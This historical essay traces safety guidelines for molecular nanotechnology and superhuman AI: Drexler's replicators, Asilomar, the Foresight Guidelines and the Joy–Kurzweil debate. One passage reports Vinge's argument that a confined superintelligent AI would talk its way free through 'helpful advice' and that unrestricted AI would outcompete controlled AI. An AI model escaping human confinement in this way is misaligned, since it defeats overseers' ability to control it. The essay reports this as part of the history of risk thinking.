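# Ethical and safety guidelines for nanotechnology and artificial intelligence: the organisations that wrote them, 1999 to 2026

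## What was feared, and the genetic engineering precedent: before 1999

Between 1999 and the mid-2000s, three small American non-profits published safety rules for technologies that nobody had yet built. The Foresight Institute and later the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build products of any size by placing molecules under programmed control. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about artificial intelligence beyond the human level. The three groups came largely from the same circle of engineers and futurists, and all worried about machines that could make more machines, or better ones, without human help. Foresight also had in mind a precedent from the 1970s, when molecular biologists put off some of their own experiments until they could agree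 on how to do them safely.

### Drexler's molecular nanotechnology

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), which divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms by the trillion. Molecular technology would handle them individually or in small groups, and put each where the designer wanted it. As evidence that this was possible, Drexler pointed to living cells, where ribosomes build proteins according to instructions in RNA.

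He proposed a more general machine of the same kind, which he called an assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description, in which the assembler is a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape that controls the arm's movements and the tools at its tip. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses them onto the unfinished product, where chemical reactions bond them in place.

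Drexler called all this "nanotechnology", a word that has caused confusion ever since because people use it for different things. Norio Taniguchi, an engineer in Tokyo, had coined it in 1974 for machining to tolerances of a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre. By 1990 the director of a Cornell laboratory was using it for devices made with chip-making techniques, and a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the synthesis of complicated molecules. Most of what companies now sell under the name consists of nanomaterials, substances made of particles or structures smaller than about 100 nanometres. Nanomaterials may be toxic, and regulators treat them much like other chemicals. Drexler's machines do not exist, but unlike nanomaterials they would follow instructions and copy themselves.

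### Replicators and grey goo

An assembler with its own instruction tape and the machinery to process raw chemicals could build another assembler. Drexler called such a machine a replicator. He allowed about a million atoms for each arm and 100 million for a simple computer, which brought the total to less than 150 million, but to be safe he assumed a billion. He based his estimate of its speed on fast enzymes, which process almost a million molecules per second, and on the length of the arm. Because the arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, it could swing back and forth about fifty million times as fast. A rate of a million atoms per second therefore seemed modest to him. At that rate, the replicator could assemble the billion atoms of a copy in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes to replicate in good conditions.

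Because every copy also makes copies, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so one replicator becomes 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, whereas a single machine making copies in sequence would produce only 36. If the atoms are carbon, 69 billion replicators weigh a little over a milligram. Drexler added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. On the same assumption, they pass that mark after about 65 doublings, or some 18 hours.

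The arithmetic is correct, and bacteria also multiply this way until they run out of food. Drexler's example replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, and he said that it needs a supply of materials, energy and instructions. To threaten anything outside the bottle, a replicator must be autonomous, meaning that it carries its own instructions and needs no outside control, and it must be able to run on materials and energy found in nature. Drexler thought engineers could build such machines. He described the accident known as grey goo in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also quotes, in which he imagined artificial "plants" crowding out real ones and tough artificial "bacteria" that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

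Writers had imagined self-copying machines displacing life since the 1910s, according to Freitas and Merkle, who trace the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators to *Engines of Creation*. In October 1987 the home-computer magazine *Compute!* repeated Drexler's figure of 68 billion copies in ten hours, but it left out his bottle of chemicals and described the replicators as feeding on "air or mud". Drexler later changed his mind about part of the scheme, and Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* quotes him as holding that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replication.

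### The same worry about AI

The corresponding argument about computers is older. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) places this passage near the start of its timeline of the subject. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, the better machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

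Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it was not.

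Later writers used "superintelligence" for an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, much like Good's ultraintelligent machine. They used "seed AI" for the AI that would start the process. It would be built to improve its own design repeatedly, and need not be superintelligent at the outset.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Once it did, he argued, progress would depend on minds faster than ours, which would produce more capable minds at ever shorter intervals, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He allowed that this might never happen. Some researchers he cited thought the computers of 1992 were within a factor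 of a thousand of the brain's raw power, while others suspected the gap might be as much as a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, he expected hardware progress to level off before anything "woke up".

Good and Vinge's argument has a weakness that Drexler's example does not. Drexler could put a figure on each round of copying, because one replicator makes one more in a stated time. Neither Good nor Vinge could say how much better each new design would be than the last, or whether the improvements would shrink as the easy ones ran out, which would prevent a runaway if it happened too quickly.

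Vinge was confident that someone would build such a machine, but doubted that people could control it. Drexler had suggested that they could confine a superhuman AI physically or bind it by rules, and use only results that they had examined. Vinge replied that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over years of his own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival. He rejected legal bans because the military and economic advantages were so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He still hoped that people could start the process well, and favoured work on combining people with computers, which he thought an easier route to superhuman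 intelligence than AI alone. The organisations that later wrote guidelines had to find some answer to these objections.

### The pause of 1974 and the meeting at Asilomar

The biologists' case began with a planned experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was learning to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, intended to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz gave up the project. Berg at first saw no real danger, but some months later he shelved the experiment too.

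Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues were less hesitant than Berg. In 1973 they put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Requests for plasmids followed, and Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that some came from scientists who wanted to do what Berg had decided against.

On 26 July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They also asked the director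 of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, a history of the regulations, gives the two principles they settled on: containment should be part of an experiment's design from the beginning, and it should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976.

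These guidelines gave each type of experiment two ratings, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes. The first was for the laboratory. P1 meant ordinary good practice, P3 meant keeping the whole room below outside air pressure, and P4 meant airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, as for the most dangerous known germs. The second was for the bacterium, which was meant to die if it escaped. EK1 required a standard laboratory strain that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and for EK3 researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

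### Why the rules held, and what they left out

According to the National Library of Medicine, every laboratory observed the 1974 pause. Legislators proposed various laws during the decade but passed none, so the guidelines depended on professional obligation and on funding from the NIH, which paid for the vast majority of the work and could stop paying. The field was also small enough that researchers could largely keep track of one another. Berg and his co-signatories wrote of "several groups" planning such experiments.

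Containment also addressed the problem that researchers could not measure the danger without doing the experiments that might cause it. Philippe Kourilsky, who was at Asilomar, spoke of "concentric circles of ignorance", a phrase *Trust in Science* quotes in an account of later bans on gene editing. Sealed rooms and weakened bacteria let researchers do the experiments at tolerable risk. Within a few years they had found the hazards to be minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules.

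Critics mostly complain that the scientists treated recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety and declined to consider who should decide about its use, and on whom. Students had raised ethical questions as early as 1971, when Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily. They argued until midnight about the ethics of genetic engineering, while Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards. Cobb (2025) recounts the episode in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. He also notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend the 1975 Asilomar meeting, and thinks that his presence would have improved the discussion of deliberate misuse. Cobb adds that most molecular biologists of the time took no part in the debate.

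Commerce was the other omission. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped to found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it to control how people used the method, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new containment rules in the race to clone the gene for insulin. This counts against the favourable account of the guidelines, because the breach happened at a university, where professional duty and public funding were supposed to ensure compliance. It shows that researchers could break the rules when there was a valuable prize for coming first, though not that the rules generally failed.

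### The Foresight Institute and its circle

Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. Many early members came from the L5 Society, a club for space-colony enthusiasts. The institute wanted molecular nanotechnology to be developed and people to be prepared for it, and in 1991 it set up a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, to pursue the research. Foresight's writers were also wary of raising false alarms. The institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, an early chapter on the risks, warned that public concern is scarce and that nobody should waste it on "trivial or illusory" problems.

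Interest in nanotechnology and AI overlapped from the start. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and discussed both technologies in it. Vinge built part of his 1993 paper around a disagreement with Drexler. Drexler later worked on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. When the Singularity Institute started in 2000, it could address readers who already took runaway technology seriously.

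Foresight's members talked about guidelines for more than a decade before they met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to draft some. Their model was the NIH Guidelines, which the Foresight Institute cited as proof that "advance preparations are possible and can be effective". It noted with approval that privately funded laboratories had kept submitting their plans for review although they were not obliged to. It also conceded that molecular machines would differ from engineered bacteria as much as a Boeing 747 differs from a sparrow. A larger difference was that Foresight in 1999 had no replicator to contain and no funder with comparable control over the field. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues knew which experiments they wanted to defer and could name people who were about to do them, and the NIH funded most of the work.

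## The Foresight Guidelines on nanotechnology: 1999 to 2000

The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored a workshop in Monterey from 19 to 21 February 1999, where twelve people met to write rules for nanotechnology that nobody could yet build. Foresight's three founders, Drexler, Peterson and Bennett, took part. So did Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Glenn Reynolds, who taught law. The others were Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker and Philippe Van Nedervelde. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds 2003) describes the participants as coming from science, defence, environmental work and the law.

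The group wanted organisations that paid for research on molecular nanotechnology to adopt the rules. In *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, a talk at Stanford in January 2000, Jacobstein explained why the group had started so early. Researchers in the field usually guessed that the technology was about fifteen years away, and he expected it between 2010 and 2020. He feared that officials would notice a danger and regulate hastily, and he hoped researchers would first adopt voluntary rules of their own. The forecast was wrong, and Foresight itself was more cautious five months later, when it called the full development of nanotechnology "still decades away".

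### From the workshop to version 3.7

The participants agreed to review their draft among themselves and at Foresight meetings before putting it on the web. According to Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), he led discussions of the draft in May and November 1999, and Merkle attached it to his testimony to Congress in June 1999. The group was still debating whether the text was ready for a wide readership in April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy published a magazine article on the dangers of self-replicating technologies.

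Robert Freitas, a specialist in self-replicating machines, then reviewed the draft critically, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. In May 2000 Jacobstein led a workshop session on version 3.6, which Joy attended as a guest. Joy suggested requiring developers to take out insurance, which would give them a financial reason to follow the rules. Jacobstein worked this and other comments into version 3.7. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June. Readers could add comments to the web page with a program called Crit.

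### Principles, development principles and design guidelines

Version 3.7 has eight general principles, seven development principles and six design guidelines. The general principles cover law, access and responsibility. They call for professional guidelines, legal liability for misuse, attention to public health and as little regulation as safety allows. The development principles set aims for organisations developing the technology, such as limiting the spread of replicators and studying their environmental effects, and the design guidelines cover the devices themselves.

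The Foresight Guidelines set only one absolute rule about the machines, which is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". They discourage, but do not forbid, evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system and mutation outside sealed laboratories. They do not rule out replicators, even autonomous ones, and one design guideline is specifically for devices that carry enough information to describe their own manufacture. The same list of built-in safety mechanisms appears word for word in both the general principles and the design guidelines, perhaps for emphasis or perhaps because the text went through so many revisions.

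The Guidelines also treated products differently from the tools that make them. Anyone should be able to buy the products of molecular manufacturing, unless those products threatened global security. The capability to develop them should go, "whenever possible", only to responsible actors who had agreed to use the Guidelines. Under such a rule, a hospital could freely buy a medical device but not the machinery that built it, because the same machinery could build a weapon.

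Much of this is too general for an inspector to check. Reynolds said the Guidelines were more like "guidelines for formulating regulations" than regulations, and thought this was right for a technology at such an early stage. The drafters wrote that the text would eventually have to become specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework.

### Controls built into the device

The most specific proposals are for embedded controls, which are safety features designed into a device. An escaped replicator, for example, is dangerous only if it can find what it needs to run and to copy itself. The Foresight Guidelines therefore propose that devices depend absolutely on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins", which are components that a device needs but cannot make. Neither should exist in any natural environment, so an escaped machine would stop for lack of fuel or be unable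 to finish a copy for lack of a vitamin.

Biologists have used the same method. Freitas and Merkle describe a therapeutic gut bacterium that lacks the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacterium survives in the gut, which supplies thymidine, but dies within 72 hours of leaving it. This control is weaker than the one Foresight wanted, because thymidine exists in nature and the bacterium could presumably live anywhere else that provided enough of it. A vitamin for nanomachines would have to be absent from nature and from the waste of the factories that used it.

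Another control is a broadcast design, in which the device stores no instructions. Drexler's original assembler read them from its own tape, but a broadcast device receives them one by one from an outside transmitter and stops when the signal does. Jacobstein compared devices that switch themselves off to a machine that stops when the operator's foot leaves the pedal. Living cells resemble the broadcast design, since their ribosomes make proteins from messages sent out by the nucleus. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which researchers blocked one of these messages and cut production of its protein by 98 per cent.

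Broadcasting instructions to devices guards against escape, because a device out of the transmitter's range can do nothing. It also guards against mutation, because a device with no blueprint cannot pass on a faulty one. But anyone who seizes or imitates the transmitter controls the devices. The Foresight Guidelines recommended encrypting the instructions to discourage piracy and irresponsible proliferation, and this would also make the transmitter harder to imitate.

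The drafters also considered that one arm of a replicator might keep working after the device broke apart or was dismantled. They proposed routing the control signals through the whole device so that no subassembly could function independently.

A termination date stops a device after a set day, even if people have lost or forgotten it. But a date a month away would come too late to stop fast copying. At the rate Drexler assumed, a replicator with enough food would have more than a ton of descendants within a day. Reynolds mentions a limit on the number of generations, which suits this case better. Twenty rounds of doubling turn one device into about a million, and at a billion carbon atoms each they would weigh about twenty billionths of a gram in total. The limit works only if every copy inherits the generation count correctly.

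The Foresight Guidelines recommend that replication systems keep audit trails, which are records of what the systems do. Investigators could use these records to trace an escaped device to its maker, and the legal penalties that the drafters proposed depend on such tracing. The records would not prevent an escape by themselves.

The safeguards were untested because nobody had a device to try them on. In *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, the abstract of a later conference talk, Jacobstein listed the safeguards' technical strengths and weaknesses among the questions he would address.

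### One copying error, with and without encryption

Most of these controls fail if replicators can lose them through mutation. A population evolves when its members multiply, pass on their features and vary. Replicators do the first two by definition, so designers must suppress variation to prevent evolution. The drafters asked for error-free copying, which no physical system achieves. In *Re: Hardware Error Checking*, a post to an online nanotechnology group, Schneider (1991) pointed out that radiation and heat will always cause some errors. He thought the best answer was an encoding method, which he credited to Merkle. In the Guidelines, this method became the rule that a device carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error "will randomize its blueprint".

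Suppose a replicator's blueprint includes a termination date, the year 2030, which in binary is 11111101110. During copying, one bit flips, changing the date to 11111111110, or 2046. Nothing else changes, so the copy still works, but it and its descendants will run sixteen years longer than they should. After the others stop in 2030, only the mutant's descendants keep multiplying, so natural selection favours the error that weakened the safety feature.

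Even if only one copy in a million contains such an error, the 69 billion replicators that Drexler's example produces in ten hours include about 69,000 new mutants. Most of the errors will do nothing or damage the copy, but some may help it spread, and later errors can add to their effect.

If the designers encrypt the blueprint with a cipher that works on blocks of 128 bits, the replicator copies the encrypted version and decrypts it only when it builds. If one bit then flips in the encrypted block that contains the year, about half of that block's 128 bits come out wrong, in no pattern, when the new device decrypts it. This corrupts both the year and the building instructions in the same block.

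A block of 128 bits can have 2¹²⁸ different contents, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even on the generous assumption that a billion billion of these would still give a working machine, the chance that a random block is one of them is about 1 in 3.4 × 10²⁰. With 69,000 such mutants, the chance that any of them works is about one in 5,000 trillion. Evolution can proceed by small steps from one working design to the next in a plain blueprint, but with encryption each small change produces a random block, which almost never works.

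This depends on the cipher, and the Guidelines do not specify one. Slides from FrisiaCrypt (2022), a cryptography meeting, compare the effect of one flipped bit in common ways of using a block cipher. In ECB and XTS, decryption scrambles the whole block, but in CTR and OFB only the corresponding bit changes, so 2030 would again become 2046 and the rule would have achieved nothing. A designer who took "randomize its blueprint" literally would also have to link the blocks, so that an error in one spoiled the rest. Otherwise a machine might keep working after an error in a block it hardly used.

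Freitas and Merkle also describe a checksum method, in which the device computes a number from the whole blueprint and builds only if that number matches a stored value. This is simpler than encrypting the blueprint, but an error in the checking mechanism could disable the check, whereas a device that cannot decrypt its blueprint has no instructions to build from.

Neither method catches a fault that bypasses the blueprint. Chris Phoenix, later a founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, gave the example of a badly made robot arm that tends to make the same mistake in every arm it builds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA. Freitas and Merkle quote both. They also give a reason to worry less. Living things tolerate small changes because they evolved through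 them, while a machine designed as a whole tends to break when a detail changes. If so, even an unencrypted blueprint would be harder to mutate successfully than a bacterium's genome, and encryption would make it harder still.

Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because an attacker does not make random errors. A replicator has to decrypt its own blueprint, so it must contain the key or some equivalent, and a skilled attacker who captured a replicator could try to extract that key. Someone with the right tools could also write a new, unencrypted blueprint. Reynolds expected such built-in protections to be effective against accidents and "helpful (though not insuperable)" against abuse, which he considered the real problem. Freitas and Merkle quote the physicist Freeman Dyson, who found the use of encryption against hijacking the most interesting idea in the Guidelines and wondered whether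 cells had evolved something similar against viruses.

### Who was to enforce the rules

Foresight had no funder like the NIH, so it had to look for other means of enforcement. One was a discount on insurance for organisations that certified their compliance, and the drafters pointed to the insurance that drivers must carry. Joy had suggested requiring insurance. Without a requirement, a discount means little to a firm that would rather go uninsured. Version 3.7 includes insurance requirements only in a list of measures that might come later. An insurer would also have had to price an accident that had never happened and that might, at worst, do more damage than any company could pay for.

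The other economic sanction was to limit access to advanced forms of the technology to those willing to regulate themselves. Governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow responsible principles should, "if possible", be at a disadvantage in access to intellectual property, technology and markets. This could work if all the leading developers accepted the Guidelines and refused to deal with anyone who did not. If the most advanced developer rejected them, the others would have nothing to withhold from it.

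Reynolds doubted that restricting access would stop a determined offender. He noted that people get round similar controls on explosives by mixing fertiliser with fuel oil, or by theft, bribery and blackmail. He had more faith in professional ethics, because colleagues can spot misconduct that officials would never notice.

The Foresight Guidelines said that accidental or wilful misuse should lead to legal liability and, where appropriate, criminal prosecution. They also raised the possibility of future laboratory certification, random inspections and stiff penalties. They acknowledged that enforcement would be imperfect but suggested that unpredictable inspections, with swift and certain consequences for violations, might deter people better than the alternatives. They did not specify who would employ the inspectors. Liability also applies only after the damage is done, and it does little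 to deter people who expect to escape it or do not care.

Others in the same circle disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Dyson thought the Guidelines perhaps "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later, as biologists had relaxed theirs. Freitas and Merkle, who had both worked on the text, wrote in 2004 that any replicator that is not inherently safe should be illegal, with national and international sanctions for violations.

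### The 99.99 per cent argument

The Foresight Guidelines rejected a ban on nanotechnology as a whole. They argued that a 100 per cent effective ban could, in theory, avoid the risks, but that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

This would be worse than no ban only if the remaining laboratory could succeed alone, which would depend on how hard the work was. According to the American Institute of Physics, Merkle told a House hearing in 1999 that developing nanotechnology's potential would be a major project, comparable to nuclear weapons or lunar rockets. If he was right, very few evaders could have managed it, at least at first, and even a ban that some evaded would have delayed the technology considerably. But those few would have been governments, and a secret government programme was one of the things Foresight most feared.

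Others imagined a much smaller group evading a ban. Admiral David Jeremiah, a retired vice-chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Foresight conference in 1995 that he pictured "five smart guys from Somalia" turning the world upside down. Reynolds quotes him to support the view that restrictions would hold back legitimate developers and give those outside the restrictions an irrevocable lead. Evasion by such a small group becomes more plausible as tools get cheaper and knowledge spreads. The 99.99 per cent argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary one in the early years, but the drafters did not distinguish between the two.

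The same arithmetic applies to the Guidelines. If 99.99 per cent of developers follow them, the other 0.01 per cent can still build a replicator without safeguards. The drafters' position makes sense only if the law-abiding majority can use the same technology to defend itself against that replicator. They took care to protect "defensive measures" from restriction. Freitas and Merkle maintained that existing defences against harmful organisms all have mechanical counterparts, which should work equally well or better. Nobody could test this in 2000. If attack turned out to be easier than defence, wide access to the technology would be more dangerous than a ban that some developers evaded.

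Experience with weapons treaties is mixed. Jacobstein later cited the treaty against biological weapons, which he said states violated on a massive scale from the start. He acknowledged that cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons had been partly effective, but attributed this to the scarcity of the raw materials. Molecular manufacturing would use carbon, which is everywhere. Yet version 3.7 itself suggested that moral repugnance might have reduced the development and use of biological weapons, even though they are relatively easy to make. If so, a prohibition can do some good without being close to 100 per cent effective.

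The drafters considered adding molecular nanotechnology to the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They objected that only the United States and other rule-following nations would comply, and would lose ground economically and militarily to those that did not. They also worried that countries would ignore rules that seemed too strict, or that research would go underground. But they saw reasonable arguments on both sides, and the Foresight Guidelines state only that the participants "as a group" endorsed no specific treaty initiative. The drafters still asked nations and non-governmental organisations to find effective ways of restricting misuse, without specifying what those might be.

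### Support without adoption

When the Guidelines came out, James Von Ehr, the president of Zyvex, said in Foresight Institute's announcement that his company fully supported them. Zyvex was among the first firms to pursue molecular nanotechnology, but it employed Merkle and Freitas by then, so its support was not independent. Von Ehr added that grant-making agencies, "even military ones", should demand a pledge of adherence before they funded advanced work. This requirement would have given the Guidelines nearly the power of the NIH rules.

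No laboratory or funder is known to have adopted version 3.7 as binding rules. Freitas and Merkle had every reason to mention an adopter when they wrote in 2004, but they name only Zyvex, as the "first corporate supporter" of the principles. Jacobstein, writing in 2006, names no adopter either. He wrote that explicit talk of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult", although he believed that the group had reached its other goal, a discussion useful to researchers, policy makers and the public. The difficulty is understandable, because a company or agency that signed would have associated itself with a catastrophe that most people had never heard of, to guard against machines it was not building.

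Peterson presented Foresight's work at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in April 2003 and later advised on amendments to a nanotechnology research bill. According to Freitas and Merkle, the Guidelines helped to shape one of the amendments. It called for a study of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, covering subjects including self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and the distribution of molecular manufacturing. The House passed the bill by a large majority in May 2003. Freitas and Merkle report that the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

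## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, and the replies: 2000 to 2003

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could lead to human extinction, and that people should give up the most dangerous parts of them. He called this relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology at all. Joy had co-founded Sun and worked on the Unix operating system and the programming language Java, so few readers could dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

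Joy traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil after a conference. Kurzweil expected people to merge with intelligent robots, which Joy had regarded as science fiction. Joy had also believed that computer chips might stop improving in about 2010. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of individual molecules had become practical. Joy now expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of the day, and thought this might be enough for an intelligent robot. He also considered the breakthrough to Drexler's assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it did not happen in that time.

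### Knowledge as a weapon

Joy compared the three technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear bombs required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large programmes. Joy thought that the new technologies would require only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities, so a small group or even one person could do damage that only states had been able to do before. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

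Self-replication would multiply the damage, because an engineered germ or a replicator makes more of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The harm would not depend on how much effort went into making the first one. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years. Runaway copying on a network at worst shuts down a service, but he thought that in the physical world it might destroy the biosphere. He quoted Drexler's passage on grey goo and added that it could begin with "a simple laboratory accident".

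Joy also worried that companies were developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed most of the older weapons in their own laboratories. Each step was small and sensible, and there was no obvious point to stop.

Joy considered two other ways out. One was to settle other planets, but this would leave most people behind, and the same dangers might follow the settlers. The other was Drexler's proposal for a defensive shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He concluded that only relinquishment was left, and admitted that it would mean "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

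### Could relinquishment work?

Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. The government had concluded that the weapons were hard to develop but easy to copy, so its own research would help its enemies. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. For the new technologies, Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and in computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before they let inspectors in. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

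Joy's reasons for alarm also make his remedy difficult. Inspectors can look for uranium, but if knowledge is all that an attacker needs, they would have to watch everyone with the right training. Joy wrote that ideas cannot be put back in a box. The treaty against biological weapons is a weak precedent, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it. The American decision is a better precedent. If the leading country's research makes a weapon easy for others to copy, that country can reduce the danger by stopping, even if some others carry on.

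Joy also never listed the experiments he wanted stopped, so an engineer who agreed with everything in his article would still not have known what to give up. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues had named two types of experiment, and any biologist could tell whether a project was one of them. Joy's suggestion of compulsory insurance, which he made to Foresight's drafters a month after his article, was more practical but far more modest.

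### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real. His reply of October 2000, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), argued that the technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Because they would come from many small advances in many fields, a broad ban would only drive the work underground. *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (Kurzweil, 2003), given to Congress, supported this argument with a calculation that electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, or about 176 in volume. At that rate, most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s, and banning nanotechnology would mean banning nearly everything. Chips did reach that scale, but most machinery is still far larger.

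Kurzweil wanted developers to give up particular designs rather than whole fields. His example was the rule in the Foresight Guidelines against replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also favoured a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions, which would leave only designs that receive them by broadcast. This was stricter than the Guidelines, which allowed a device to carry its own instructions if they were encrypted.

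Engineers can apply a rule of this kind because it describes a machine. It also places little burden on honest developers, since manufacturing doesn't require a replicator that can survive in the wild. For both reasons, the rule should work well against accidents. It would give much less protection against the small hostile group that Joy feared, which would ignore the rule and could learn most of what it needed from permitted research.

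Kurzweil argued that deliberate attacks could be met with defences, as they had been with computer viruses. People also make these self-replicating programs on purpose, yet antivirus software has kept the networks running. Joy had already argued that the comparison was weak because a computer network can recover after a virus shuts it down. Kurzweil replied that the low stakes also made people more willing to release viruses and less determined to stop them. Both points are fair, but neither shows that defenders would win against physical replicators. Showing that required estimates of how fast a replicator could spread and how soon anyone would notice it.

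### Society's part in the forecast

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, objected to how Joy had made his forecast. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accused most technological prophets of "tunnel vision" for predicting a technology's path without considering the people who will use, regulate or refuse it. Governments, courts, markets and protest movements all change a technology as it develops, so its path is less fixed than it looks. In the 1950s, they noted, enthusiasts expected a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, but neither happened.

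An example in Joy's own article supports them. He noted that the American government had approved about 50 genetically engineered crops for unlimited release, and that the public seemed to be rejecting unlabelled genetically modified food. Consumers had begun to push back without anyone first deciding to give up the technology.

But consumers had time to object, because the crops spread over several years and nobody thought a single field could destroy the world. Joy warned that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly. Institutions that learn from their mistakes are of little use if the first one kills everyone. Brown and Duguid's argument is therefore stronger for the slow commercial development they described than for the accident that worried Joy most.

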